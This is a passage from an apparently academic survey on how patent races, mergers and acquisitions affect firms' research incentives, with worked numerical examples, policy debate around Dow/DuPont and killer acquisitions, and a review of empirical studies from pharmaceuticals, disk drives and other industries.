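The incumbent's payoff is the same as an entrant's except for m, the yearly profit from the current product, which the incumbent earns until someone makes the discovery. As in the previous section, each firm spends until h′(V − Π) = 1, where Π is the value of still being in the race. Current profits make Π larger for the incumbent, so it gains less from success and spends less than an entrant.

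When the date of innovation is certain, an incumbent that narrowly beats the entrant sacrifices almost none of its old profits, because the entrant was about to end them anyway. Under uncertainty, the entrant might not have succeeded for years, so an incumbent that works faster brings forward the end of its own monopoly in the old product. The drastic innovation also removes the efficiency effect, which would otherwise have strengthened the incumbent's incentive to invest.

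The incumbent's existing profit slows its research more when the race is likely to last longer. A monopoly worth 6 at a 10% discount rate earns 0.6 a year. If the incumbent already earns that much and costs are the same as in the previous section, it researches at a speed of 3.32 and the entrant at 3.35. The speeds are so close because both firms expect a discovery within about two months, which leaves the incumbent little old profit to protect. If the same speed cost twenty times as much, the race would last about three years. The incumbent's speed would be 0.155 and the entrant's 0.184, giving the incumbent a 46% chance of winning.

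Reinganum concluded that persistent monopoly was far less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested. That conclusion is less secure for smaller innovations. With the non-drastic profits in the table and the original costs, the incumbent does research at a rate of 2.40 and the entrant at 1.83. The incumbent wins 57% of the time, and still wins 54% of the time if research costs twenty times as much. Uncertainty about discovery makes the replacement effect matter to the incumbent again, but in these examples the efficiency effect outweighs it whenever losing would leave the incumbent in a duopoly. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* likewise credits Reinganum with showing that the incentive to preempt is strongest when the innovation is non-drastic.

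### An incumbent that commits first

In Reinganum's model, firms choose their R&D effort simultaneously. Etro lets the incumbent commit first, for example by building laboratories or hiring researchers before entrants choose their own effort. The result depends on whether new firms can enter.

With a fixed number of firms, the incumbent commits to less research than it would if all firms chose simultaneously. Investments are strategic complements in a pay-as-you-go race, so the entrants respond by investing less too, though each still invests more than the incumbent. The incumbent therefore keeps its current monopoly for longer.

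With free entry, the incumbent cannot prolong its current profits by slowing down. If it does, more entrants join until the next one would expect to lose money, and the industry discovery rate returns to its previous level. The replacement effect therefore disappears. The incumbent then chooses the R&D effort that maximizes its expected profit from the race, and in Etro's model this effort is greater than any entrant's.

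In the previous section's entry example, where the prize is 10 and the entry fee is 1, each entrant has a discovery rate of 4.5 and the incumbent has a rate of 5. If we allow fractional numbers of firms, the incumbent's investment reduces the number of entrants from 5.5 to 4.4, but the industry discovery rate stays at 24.65.

Etro concludes for competition policy that, if incumbents can commit first, a market where the same firm keeps winning may be open to entry, while one where leadership keeps changing hands must have barriers that keep new firms out. Models with simultaneous choices imply the reverse, and he says that which assumption fits is an empirical question. The result also depends on the incumbent moving first. If an entrant commits first, the incumbent does no research. When fixed costs are high and there is room for only a few firms, Etro could not rule out special cases in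 which the incumbent invests less than its followers. His result therefore gives little guidance about industries that only a few developers can afford to enter.

### Sharing results without merging

Firms can also cooperate during a race while remaining separate. Grossman and Shapiro examined licensing, in which the leader sells its stage-one result to the follower. Licensing saves the follower from repeating that work and lets a second laboratory start on the final stage. It also starts the most expensive phase of the race immediately.

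In the two-stage example, the firms' combined value is 6.74 when one is ahead and 6.54 when both are in the final stage, so no fee would make a licence worthwhile for both. At a discount rate of 100% a year, the values would be 5.11 and 5.62, and a licence could benefit both firms. In the paper's simulations, licensing is likewise more attractive when firms are impatient, when the prize is small, or when extra speed quickly becomes expensive. The last two conditions keep the final stage from becoming too costly.

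In a research joint venture, the firms coordinate their spending in stage one, share the result and then compete in stage two. Grossman and Shapiro also consider an intermediate patent, which goes to the first firm to finish stage one and forces the other to stop. The table compares both arrangements with independent firms and with a single owner who runs both laboratories and shares results between them.

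| Arrangement from the start | Speed per laboratory in stage one | Speed in the final stage | Expected time to discovery | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firms | 1.79 | 2.01 for a leader, 3.37 each if level | 8 months | 4.8 |
| Research joint venture | 0.52 | 3.37 each | 13 months | 5.5 |
| Intermediate patent | 2.76 | 0.90, one laboratory only | 15 months | 5.3 |
| One owner | 0.61 | 0.66 each | 19 months | 7.5 |

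The joint venture slows stage one more than a full merger does, because the partners know they will spend much of the value of the stage-one result on competing in stage two. But the full merger slows both stages. An intermediate patent speeds up stage one, because the winner now shuts out its rival, but the one laboratory left in stage two then has little reason to hurry.

Grossman and Shapiro found that a joint venture can lower the firms' combined profits when fixed costs are high or the prize is small. Without the venture, the follower would have quit after stage one, sparing both firms an expensive contest. They assumed that firms could not coordinate the final stage. In their model, firms that could coordinate it would always choose to, though the prize might shrink if both then sold the product. Where faster development benefits buyers more than the firms, a joint venture limited to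 early research therefore slows development less than a merger does.

### Which laboratories come under one owner

The effect of a merger depends on the merging firms' positions in the race. The next table compares three mergers in the two-stage race, now with a third laboratory. In the first two rows, one laboratory has reached the final stage and two have not. In the last row, all three have reached it. In each case, the merged firm keeps both its laboratories open and shares results between them, and the prize stays at 10.

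| Laboratories that merge | Expected time to discovery | Merging pair's payoff | Remaining laboratory's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and one follower | 99 → 107 days | 5.63 → 7.24 | 0.48 → 0.37 |
| Two followers | 99 → 87 days | 0.96 → 1.45 | 5.15 → 4.74 |
| Two of three level rivals | 30 → 38 days | 3.96 → 4.26 | 1.98 → 2.44 |

A merger between two rivals that are both in the final stage lengthens the expected wait the most, by about a quarter, because it removes business stealing where rivalry is most intense. A leader that buys a follower also removes a rival, but it can immediately use the follower's laboratory for the final stage, so the delay is only 8%. The difference between the two cases is larger when there is no third laboratory. A merger then makes the expected wait about twice as long if one firm is ahead and about five times as long if both are in the final stage.

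Merging the two followers speeds up the discovery. When either finishes stage one, both laboratories now enter the final stage, so the pair works harder to catch up, and the leader speeds up from 2.43 to 2.63 to stay ahead. The leader is worse off as a result. The discovery comes sooner only because the merged laboratories share the stage-one result. If each had to finish stage one on its own, the expected wait would rise to 106 days, about the same as when the leader buys a follower.

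Other assumptions about progress could change this ranking. If a small lead makes a follower quit, buying that follower removes a competitor that would have left anyway, so the effect on research depends only on whether the follower's laboratory stays open. In Doraszelski's model with ψ equal to 1, total spending for a given amount of combined knowledge is highest when the firms are unequal. A merger between leader and follower might then remove more research than a merger between equals.

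Existing profits make the delay longer. In the drastic example with the original research costs, an independent incumbent and entrant expect a discovery in about 55 days. If the incumbent buys the entrant and keeps both laboratories open, each runs at 0.4 and the expected wait rises to 15 months. A single owner with no existing product would take nine months. The extra six months come from the replacement effect, because no rival now threatens the incumbent's old monopoly.

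## What a merger does to research incentives

A firm that buys a rival also gains control of the rival's prices, which changes what a discovery is worth to it. The earlier merger examples left this out by keeping the prize the same whoever owned the laboratories. Since about 2017, economists have built models in which merging firms coordinate both research and prices. Most of these models ignore when a discovery happens and give each laboratory a single attempt, which either succeeds or fails.

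### Two laboratories and two possible products

Suppose two laboratories each try to develop a new product. Each chooses its probability of success, p, at a cost of kp²/2, so a higher k makes success more expensive. If only one succeeds, it earns 1. If both succeed as rivals, each earns d. A merged firm that owns both products earns m.

For an independent laboratory whose rival succeeds with probability q, success is worth 1 if the rival fails and d if it does not. The laboratory raises p until the expected gain equals the marginal cost:

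1 − q + qd = kp

When both laboratories choose the same p, this gives p = 1/(1 + k − d).

A merged firm also gains 1 from a success if its other laboratory fails. But if the other laboratory succeeds, the firm already has a product worth 1, so the second success adds only m − 1. If it runs both laboratories equally, it chooses p = 1/(2 + k − m). The merger therefore raises effort only if m is greater than 1 + d. D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues (2026), in *Mergers and Investments in New Products*, prove the same condition for a general cost function.

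The merger changes the value of a second success from d to m − 1, and this change has two parts:

(m − 1) − d = (m − 2d) − (1 − d)

The term m − 2d is the extra profit from setting the two prices together, and it encourages research. The term 1 − d is business stealing, which discourages research because a merged firm counts it as its own loss.

In the table, k is 1.5. The profits for close and distant substitutes come from D'Annunzio and colleagues' formulas for a market in which buyers' tastes are spread around a circle and each product suits the buyers nearest to it.

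| Products | m | d | Gain from joint pricing | Business stealing | Effort, independent | Effort, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, rivals compete away all profit | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Identical, rivals keep some profit | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Close substitutes | 1.50 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Distant substitutes | 1.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
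| Unrelated | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The two effects cancel in the first row and are absent in the last. In the rows between them, the merger can raise or lower research effort, and the changes are fairly small.

Federico, Langus and Valletti (2018) separated the same two channels for firms that improve products they already sell. The survey *Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025) reports that joint pricing increased the gain from innovation for every demand function Federico and his co-authors simulated. But business stealing had a larger effect, so the merging firms did less research. Their rivals did more, but the industry total still fell. The simulations did not include shared knowledge or cost savings, and the table shows that joint pricing can outweigh business stealing in other settings.

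More research does not necessarily benefit buyers. In the row for close substitutes, the merger raises effort from 0.46 to 0.50, but buyers' expected surplus (what the products are worth to them minus what they pay) falls by 46%, because buyers face one seller instead of two if both laboratories succeed. But D'Annunzio and colleagues found cases in which a merger of the only two firms left buyers better off. In these cases, the cost of research rose almost in proportion to the probability of success, so a small increase in the reward produced a large increase in effort.

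### Closing one laboratory

The analysis so far assumes that the merged firm runs its two laboratories equally. In *The innovation theory of harm*, Denicolò and Polo (2018) object that the firm may prefer to close one and expand the other. They illustrate this with a merger between the only two firms pursuing a line of research, the kind of merger Shapiro thought most likely to harm innovation.

In one example with two competing firms, a discovery is worth €100 and each euro of research adds 1.25 percentage points to a laboratory's probability of success. If both firms succeed, each has a 50% chance of getting the patent. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm invests €32 and succeeds 40% of the time, so at least one succeeds 64% of the time. A merged firm would invest €80 in a single laboratory and be certain of success. Even with the original total of €64, a single laboratory would succeed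 80% of the time, because no money would be spent on making the same discovery twice.

That example assumes constant returns, so doubling the spending doubles the probability. The result can also hold with diminishing returns, for example when the cost of reaching probability p is kp²/2. The next table uses this formula with k = 0.8, m = 1 and d = 0.25. The last column shows buyers' surplus relative to their surplus under a monopolist, assuming that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

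| Arrangement | Effort per laboratory | Chance of at least one success | Combined profit | Buyers' expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Merged, two equal laboratories | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Merged, one laboratory | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In this case, the merged firm does best by closing one of its two laboratories, which raises the chance of a discovery from 87% to 100%. An analyst who assumed the firm would keep both laboratories running equally would predict a fall to 80%.

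Buyers still lose about 40% of their expected surplus. If the laboratories had remained rivals, there would have been a 42% chance that both would succeed, which would have given buyers a much lower price. This loss cannot occur in Denicolò and Polo's example because only one firm ever gets the patent. Buyers there face a monopoly with or without the merger, so a higher chance of discovery only benefits them.

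The argument also depends on how quickly research becomes more expensive. With identical products and this cost formula, the merged firm closes a laboratory only if k is below 1, and in that case it spends enough on the remaining laboratory to guarantee success. At k = 1.2, the merged firm earns 0.45 with two equal laboratories and 0.42 with one, so it keeps both open and does less research than the independent firms. Few research projects can be guaranteed to succeed at any level of spending, so this version of the closure result is a poor guide to speculative research. Other cost curves give milder outcomes, in which the firm shrinks one laboratory and expands the other.

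Denicolò and Polo think the conditions for concentrating research are often realistic. Most estimates they cite imply that 10% more research spending yields 5% to 7% more inventions across an industry, and returns may diminish more slowly within a single firm. Concentration is also more attractive when laboratories follow similar approaches and tend to succeed together, but less so when their products would differ, because the firm then has a use for both. Federico, Langus and Valletti acknowledged in their 2018 paper that their result holds only if returns diminish fast enough.

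### Improving a product already on sale

Many research projects make an existing product slightly better or cheaper to produce. The value of a cost reduction depends mainly on how much the firm sells. Cutting the unit cost by 1 is worth 100 to a firm that sells 100 units, but only 80 if it raises its price after a merger and sells 80. In the baseline model of Motta and Tarantino (2021), which builds on this logic, a merger reduces cost-cutting research if and only if it would have raised prices with technology held fixed. In that model, an authority that had already checked the effect on prices would learn nothing more by examining cost-cutting research separately.

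Quality improvements are different because they attract customers directly, including the merging partner's customers. Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili (2024) show that the merger's effect on research incentives then depends on two diversion ratios. The price diversion ratio is the share of customers lost through a price increase who switch to the partner's product. The innovation diversion ratio is the share of customers gained through a quality improvement who come from the partner.

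The comparison is simplest for a merger that leaves prices unchanged because savings in production costs exactly offset the incentive to raise them. Suppose each firm earned a margin of μ per unit before the merger, and call the price diversion ratio D and the innovation diversion ratio I. A merged firm has less reason to hold its price down, since it recovers a share D of the customers that a price increase drives away. It keeps the old price only if its margin has risen to μ/(1 − D). Each customer won by a quality improvement now brings this larger margin, but a share I of those customers were already buying from the firm. The return on quality is therefore multiplied by

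(1 − I)/(1 − D)

If 30% of the customers a firm loses by raising its price go to its merger partner, and half of the customers it wins by improving quality come from that partner, the merger multiplies its incentive to improve quality by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.71. This is a 29% cut. If the two percentages are swapped, the incentive rises by 40%. After such a merger, a firm has more reason to invest if its improvements mostly attract people who previously bought neither product, and less if they mostly attract its partner's customers.

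When the merger also changes prices, the diversion ratios alone no longer determine its effect on research incentives. Higher prices usually reduce sales, so an improvement that raises profit per unit earns that extra profit on fewer units.

### Shared knowledge and efficiency gains

Research can also help rivals. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million, earns the laboratory that runs it $0.9 million, and saves a rival $0.3 million because the rival can read the results in a patent. An independent laboratory would not run the experiment, but it would if it merged with the rival, because the merged firm would get both benefits. Economists call the rival's benefit a spillover. Jullien and Lefouili (2018), in *Horizontal Mergers and Innovation*, argue that authorities should consider spillovers from the start of a merger review instead of leaving the companies to raise them in their defence.

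A merger may also spread knowledge that would otherwise stay secret. In another example from Denicolò and Polo, two firms each make 50 units at a cost of 30 per unit. Either can spend 80 to cut the unit cost to 28, or 1,600 to cut it to 10. The larger improvement would save an independent firm only 1,000, so each chooses the smaller one. A merged firm can apply the larger improvement to all 100 units, saving 2,000, so it makes the larger investment.

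Licensing could in principle achieve the same result without a merger. The other firm would save 1,000 by using the new method. But if the inventor negotiates a license only after paying for the research and gets half of that saving, its total return is 1,500, still less than the research cost. An agreement before the research began could solve the problem, though Denicolò and Polo note that firms rarely license inventions they have not yet made.

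Output is fixed in this example, so buyers neither gain nor lose. When firms choose their output, sharing can lower prices after a merger, but only if each plant's unit costs rise steeply as it produces more. With constant unit costs, the merged firm still does more research, but buyers pay more.

Strong patents reduce accidental spillovers, which weakens one argument for merging. But they also keep rivals from using each other's discoveries, which leaves more for a merged firm to share. Lefouili and Madio know of no theoretical study of which effect is larger.

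Merging firms also often claim that they will do research more cheaply by combining staff, data or equipment. In the first model, with identical products, k = 1.5 and d = 0.25, k must fall by one-sixth, to 1.25, for the merged firm to restore the original effort. Buyers would still be worse off, since the merged firm charges a monopoly price when both laboratories succeed.

Free entry weakens the effect of such savings, much as it did in Etro's model. Marshall and Parra (2023), whose work Lefouili and Madio summarise, study an industry in which firms repeatedly displace one another as technological leader. In their model, a small saving at the merged firm drives out some followers and lowers total research spending without changing the pace of innovation, which rises only if the saving is large.

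A merger can also help when nobody knows whether a line of research will work. If one laboratory succeeds, its rival learns that the approach is sound, so each has a reason to wait for the other. In a model by Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova (2025), a merged firm has no such reason and makes the first discovery sooner, but it may then abandon a second discovery that would compete with the first. They conclude that authorities should be more lenient toward mergers when it is less certain that the research will succeed at all.

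### When a third firm stays independent

When two of three firms merge, the third firm's response can offset or reinforce the change in the merging firms' research. D'Annunzio and colleagues show that the third firm has more reason to do research even if the merging firms keep their effort the same, because if all the laboratories succeed, it will face one competitor that sets two prices together instead of two that undercut each other.

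The table applies the one-attempt model to three laboratories with identical products and k = 1.5. Firms choose how much to sell and demand is linear, so a sole seller earns 1, two rivals earn 0.44 each, and three earn 0.25 each.

| | Before the merger | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, each merging laboratory | 41% | 33% |
| Chance of success, outsider | 41% | 46% |
| Chance of at least one success | 79% | 76% |
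| Merging pair's combined payoff | 0.247 | 0.246 |
| Outsider's payoff | 0.123 | 0.160 |

The outsider's chance of success rises by about six percentage points. Two of those points come directly from softer competition and the rest from the merging firms' lower effort. The industry becomes slightly less likely to make the discovery, and buyers' expected surplus falls by 13%. The merging firms gain nothing, so the deal would be worthwhile for them only if it also saved them money.

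When products are differentiated, the merging firms may do more research after a merger, and so may the outsider. D'Annunzio and colleagues rule out only the case in which both do less. In their simulations, a merger from three firms to two always hurt buyers, even when all the firms increased their research effort. In one case calculated from their formulas, effort at each of the three laboratories rises very slightly after the merger, but buyers lose about 14% of their expected surplus.

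If a merger makes research cheaper, the merged firm does more of it, and a rival outside the merger responds by doing less. Savings in production discourage the rival more because they also reduce what it can earn when its research succeeds.

### Dow/DuPont and the reply

The European Commission applied this reasoning in its 2017 review of the merger of Dow and DuPont, two chemical companies that both developed pesticides. According to Jullien and Lefouili, the Commission's earlier innovation cases concerned specific products late in development. In Dow/DuPont, it considered the merger's effect on the companies' overall research, including products they had not yet begun to research.

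In the decision, as quoted by Denicolò and Polo, the Commission argued that each merging firm would take into account the harm its projects did to the other's, and would therefore invest less in competing projects. The Commission wrote that this effect "follows the basic logic of unilateral effects". Unilateral effects are the changes a merged firm makes without colluding with anyone, such as raising the price of one product because some of the lost customers will buy its other product.

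The Commission approved the merger on condition that DuPont sell its global crop-protection research organisation, including laboratories, staff and projects in development. In D'Annunzio and colleagues' model, transferring research capacity to an existing rival raises the rival's effort and lowers the merged firm's. If the merged firm instead has to license its finished discoveries to the rival, at least one of the two firms does less research, because the merged firm keeps less of what it discovers and the rival can obtain discoveries without making them.

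Critics called the Commission's argument the innovation theory of harm. Denicolò and Polo accept that a merger can reduce research but reject the presumption that it generally does. They say the models behind the presumption leave out closure and knowledge sharing. They also point out that in Motta and Tarantino's model, a merger that leaves prices unchanged also leaves research unchanged, so the model does not support blocking such a merger. If authorities want a presumption, they suggest a neutral one.

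Jullien and Lefouili reject the analogy with prices. If two products are substitutes, a merged firm can be expected to raise prices unless its costs fall. But substitution alone doesn't imply that the firm will do less research, because higher profit margins make each newly won customer more valuable, and research can have spillovers that price cuts do not. Both replies received funding from Compass Lexecon, an economics consultancy, and Baker McKenzie, a law firm.

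The replies are right that the theory does not support a general presumption about research. The first table shows this even without closure, spillovers or savings. But Lefouili and Madio conclude that, if research costs do not rise too steeply, a merger without spillovers or savings harms buyers in many common models of similar firms with one product each. That harm often comes from higher prices, which ordinary merger review already examines. A separate theory of innovation harm matters most for mergers that would leave prices unchanged. Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili's comparison of diversion ratios applies to these mergers. In their model, the Commission's conclusion holds if a firm that improves its quality would draw a larger share of its new customers from its merger partner than it would by cutting its price.

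A merger can change which projects firms choose as well as how much research they do. In a model by Letina (2016), independent firms take on some expensive projects because fewer rivals pursue them. A merger weakens this motive, so the industry tries fewer approaches. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2022) study firms that divide a fixed budget between two projects. A firm that puts more into one project hurts its rivals in that project but helps them in the other. A merged firm takes both effects into account, and buyers may gain or lose as a result.

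### Buying an entrant

Sometimes the target has a promising project but no product yet. In the non-drastic example from the previous section, the incumbent's monopoly is worth 6 now and 10 with the new technology, while a successful entrant earns 5 and leaves the incumbent 2. Suppose the entrant has a working prototype, and turning it into a product costs 4.5.

The entrant would develop the product for a net gain of 0.5. An incumbent that owned the prototype would not, because the replacement effect limits its gain to 4, which is less than the development cost. The incumbent would still want to buy the entrant and shelve the project, because this would keep its monopoly profit at 6 instead of letting its profit fall to 2. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) called this a killer acquisition. In this example, it happens only if development costs between 4 and 5. If development costs less than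 4, the incumbent develops the product after the acquisition, and customers lose only the competition between the two firms.

An acquisition can also rescue a project. If development costs 3 and the start-up cannot raise the money, the product reaches the market only if the incumbent buys the start-up. Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2024) argue that the purchase price helps show whether a start-up needs rescuing. A start-up that could earn a net 2 by itself will not sell for less than 2, while one that cannot continue alone will accept much less. They recommend that authorities commit to allowing cheap takeovers and blocking expensive ones, even though this would block some beneficial ones.

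The prospect of a sale also changes how much research a start-up does, an effect economists call innovation for buyout. When development costs 3, the prototype is worth 2 to the start-up without a sale. A sale raises the two firms' combined value from 4 to 7, and if they share the gain equally, the start-up gets 3.5. With the quadratic research costs used above, it would put 75% more effort into creating the prototype. When development costs 4.5, a sale raises the start-up's payoff from 0.5 to 2.25, so it would put in four and a half times as much effort to invent something that the acquirer will shelve. More research by start-ups is therefore weak evidence that acquisitions benefit customers.

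Repeated acquisitions may eventually discourage research. In a later model by Denicolò and Polo (2025), described in Lefouili and Madio's survey, each purchase strengthens the incumbent's hold on its customers. Future start-ups would then earn less by competing alone, so they have to accept lower offers. The first few acquisitions encourage research, but the harm from a long series can outweigh that gain. Denicolò and Polo suggest a policy that is lenient towards a weakly dominant firm and becomes strict as its dominance grows.

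Start-ups may also change what they work on. Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2024) find that if an acquisition would be profitable enough for the incumbent, a start-up shifts effort from a project that does not compete with the incumbent to one that does. Callander and Matouschek (2022) find that start-ups choose less novel projects, because a product close to the incumbent's is a more effective threat in negotiations.

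### Buying a rival during the race

Firms may also wait to see how a race develops before deciding whether to merge. In Kyle and Meng's *Strategic Acquisitions and Investments in a Duopoly Patent Race under Uncertainty*, a large firm races a small one for a patent and can spend faster. Each month the large firm may offer to buy all or part of the small one, at a transaction cost of 20% of the price. The patent's value and the cost of finishing each project change unpredictably during the race.

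The large firm does not always buy the small one, and its timing depends on what it expects the small firm to do. It typically buys when it has had setbacks, the patent has become more valuable and the small firm is about to start investing. It also tends to buy when neither firm is investing and the small one is about to start early to preempt it. In both cases the acquisition prevents or delays research that would have taken place.

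After a full acquisition, the owner follows the joint-profit benchmark, which usually means running only one laboratory. The owner keeps the other in reserve and restarts it if the first keeps having bad luck. The number of laboratories active just after the merger therefore understates how many the owner may eventually use.

A partial stake can slow research without giving the large firm control. The large firm has less reason to compete once it owns part of the small firm, because winning the race would destroy some of its own investment. This tends to happen when the small firm is ahead and active but then suffers setbacks, while the large firm is about to start investing. In one possible sequence, the large firm buys a small stake, then a larger one, and stays out of the race after each purchase. It later starts competing, which lowers the small firm's value, and buys the rest at the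 lower price. It then stops its own research while the acquired laboratory continues.

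## What industry data and experiments show

In the models, having fewer rivals can either increase or reduce research, depending on how laboratories pay for it, who is ahead and what each firm already sells. Economists have studied particular industries to see which happens. Some compare merged firms with similar firms that did not merge. Others fit a model to an industry's history and calculate what would have happened with different firms in it. Their results often conflict, partly because research spending, patents and finished products can move in different directions after a merger.

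### The inverted U across industries

The best-known result comes from Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), who reported in *Competition and Innovation: an Inverted-U Relationship* that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. They followed British industries over time and measured innovation by the patents that British firms obtained in the United States, as described in the 2002 working paper. They measured competition by the Lerner index, the share of a product's price that exceeds its cost.

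They explain the curve by the technological gap between firms. When two firms are level, tougher competition lowers what they earn by staying level, so each tries harder to get ahead. When a firm is behind, tougher competition lowers what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less. As competition increases, more industries come to have a leader and a laggard, and the discouraging effect on laggards outweighs the incentive for level firms to get ahead.

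Later studies did not all find the same curve. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and patents in American data, and suggested that firms were closer together technologically in British industries than in American ones. Correa and Ornaghi (2014), also using American data, found a positive relationship. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, suspect that cross-industry studies disagree because the effect of competition depends on features that differ between industries and perhaps over time.

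Even a reliable inverted U would be weak evidence about mergers. Profit margins can fall without any change in the number of laboratories, and a successful invention can itself raise margins. Lefouili and Madio add that the usual measures of competition do not capture the distinguishing feature of a merger, that two firms start making their decisions together.

### Mergers that took place

Studying actual mergers avoids that problem but creates others. Lefouili and Madio cite three from Gilbert: authorities block or alter the mergers that worry them most, firms that merge differ from firms that do not, and few datasets cover enough years to capture the full effect on innovation.

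The first of these problems is serious for the most concentrated industries. Igami and Uetake (2019), in slides for *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, cite the Federal Trade Commission's record in high-technology industries from 1996 to 2011. The Commission blocked no mergers from five firms to four and a third of those from four to three. It blocked every merger from three to two or from two to one, so those mergers have no outcomes to study.

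Most of the direct evidence on research comes from the pharmaceutical industry. Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019), in *How mergers affect innovation*, studied 65 mergers between drug companies that the European Commission reviewed between 1991 and 2007. They matched merging firms with others that had seemed equally likely to merge, and compared how their patent applications changed. The merging firms applied for fewer patents three years after the merger, and the gap was wider after four. The decline was concentrated in markets where firms had been the most innovative before the merger.

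Patenting and research spending also fell at the merging firms' rivals. Most of the merger models in the previous section imply the opposite, but in Lee and Wilde's race model the firm outside the merger also reduces its research effort. Haucap and colleagues report that a patent race model can explain their results if the firms were already research-intensive before the merger.

Studies of drug mergers have reached different results. Ornaghi (2009) looked at mergers among the largest drug makers between 1998 and 2004 and found that they led to less research spending and fewer patents. Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2007) studied drug and biotechnology firms from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, research spending grew more slowly after a merger, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for how likely each firm was to merge.

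A company may buy a rival because it is running out of promising drugs, in which case its research might have shrunk even without the merger. Ornaghi, and separately Haucap and colleagues, also tried to correct for such differences by matching merging firms with similar firms that didn't merge. But researchers can match firms only on what they observe, and a company knows more about its unfinished projects than outsiders do. On balance, the pharmaceutical evidence suggests that research declines after mergers, but it doesn't show how much of the decline the mergers caused.

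Studies that pool many industries reach similar conclusions, but their measures need careful interpretation. Szücs (2014) examined mergers notified to American or European authorities between 1990 and 2009 and found that research spending as a share of sales fell at both the buyers and the firms they bought. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) attributes the buyers' decline to a sharp rise in their sales, so the decline is not evidence that they cut research.

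Stiebale and Szücs looked at rivals instead, because rivals do not share in the merging firms' cost savings. After 194 mergers and acquisitions that European authorities cleared between 1999 and 2007, rivals raised their markups over cost by 2% to 4% compared with similar firms, and their investment and innovation declined after about two years. This suggests that competition weakened. The study did not measure innovation at the merging firms, so total innovation in the industry could have risen or fallen.

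Airline mergers allow a cleaner comparison, though the evidence concerns service quality rather than research. Chen and Gayle (2019) studied the mergers of Delta with Northwest and Continental with United, and measured how directly each airline's itineraries took passengers to their destinations. Routes became more direct where the merging airlines had not competed and less direct where they had. Both groups of routes involved the same companies merging at the same time, so differences between merging and non-merging firms cannot easily explain the contrast.

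Investment per firm can also rise while total investment falls. Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2018) studied mobile phone markets in OECD countries between 2002 and 2014 and estimated that an average merger from four equal operators to three raises customers' bills by 16.3% and investment per operator by 19.3%. Three operators that each invest 19.3% more would together invest about 10% less than the original four. Their own estimates for total investment were inconclusive, and they measured spending on networks and equipment, not research.

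### Spending, patents and products

The number of patents can rise while their quality falls. Valentini (2012) found that after mergers in the American medical device and photographic equipment industries between 1988 and 1996, merged firms obtained more patents, but these were less original and had less influence on later inventions. Doan and Mariuzzo, in *Digital platform mergers and innovation*, found that mergers in cloud computing increased the number of patents granted. Without a measure of quality or of new services, it is hard to know how much customers gained.

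The hard disk drive industry is a rare case in which researchers can compare several measures after the same mergers. In 2011 and 2012, Seagate bought Samsung's disk drive business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's, while Toshiba acquired some of Hitachi's production lines. These deals reduced the number of manufacturers from five to three. Bennato and colleagues collected data from 2007 to 2016 on research, patents, new models and the price buyers paid per gigabyte. The table shows the simple change between the periods before and after the mergers.

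| Firm | Research intensity | Patent activity | New models | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Up | Up, weak evidence | Up | Down |
| Western Digital | Up | No clear change | Down | Down |
| Toshiba | Up | Down | Up, weak evidence | Down |

Toshiba's patenting fell while its research intensity and perhaps its number of new models rose, so patents alone give an incomplete picture of its innovation. Across the sample, research spending predicted new models and prices better than patents did. A merger can also reduce patenting without reducing useful research, because firms that no longer compete have less need for duplicate or defensive patents.

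The mergers may not have caused these changes. Western Digital's research intensity began to rise about two years before the mergers, and Toshiba's jumped in 2009, possibly because it had acquired Fujitsu's disk business. Every disk drive manufacturer took part in the mergers, so Bennato and colleagues had to use makers of solid-state drives and flash memory as the comparison group. These firms sold a newer technology and may have changed their own research in response to the mergers.

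With this comparison group, Seagate improved on all the measures, and Western Digital's results were mixed. In the 2021 version of their study, Bennato and colleagues attribute the differences between firms to the severity of the conditions that competition authorities imposed. Authorities outside China approved Seagate's purchase without conditions but required Western Digital to sell production lines to Toshiba. The case shows that consolidation from five firms to three does not necessarily reduce research at the surviving firms, but it is too small to show what such mergers usually do.

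### Abandoned drug projects and forced break-ups

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, whose model the previous section described, also looked for killer acquisitions in data on more than 16,000 drug projects. They compared how often development continued after a takeover in projects that overlapped with the buyer's own drugs and in those that did not. A project counted as overlapping if it treated the same kind of condition through the same biological mechanism.

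Buyers were less likely to continue the overlapping projects, especially when they faced little competition or their own patents had many years left. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which buyers had to notify American antitrust authorities, which is hard to explain if buyers stopped the projects only for scientific reasons. The estimate does not include projects that start-ups began because they hoped to sell them, so it does not measure the total effect of takeovers on drug research.

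Forced break-ups show what happens when concentration falls. After the Second World War the Allies broke up IG Farben, Germany's dominant chemical company, because of its part in the war economy. Its research record was not the reason, so the case is more informative than an ordinary merger. Poege (2022) compared areas of chemistry by how much the break-up reduced concentration and found that patenting rose strongly where concentration fell. Most of the increase came from German firms that had never belonged to IG Farben. However, Germany was rebuilding its whole economy at the time, and comparing areas of chemistry cannot remove every other influence on patenting.

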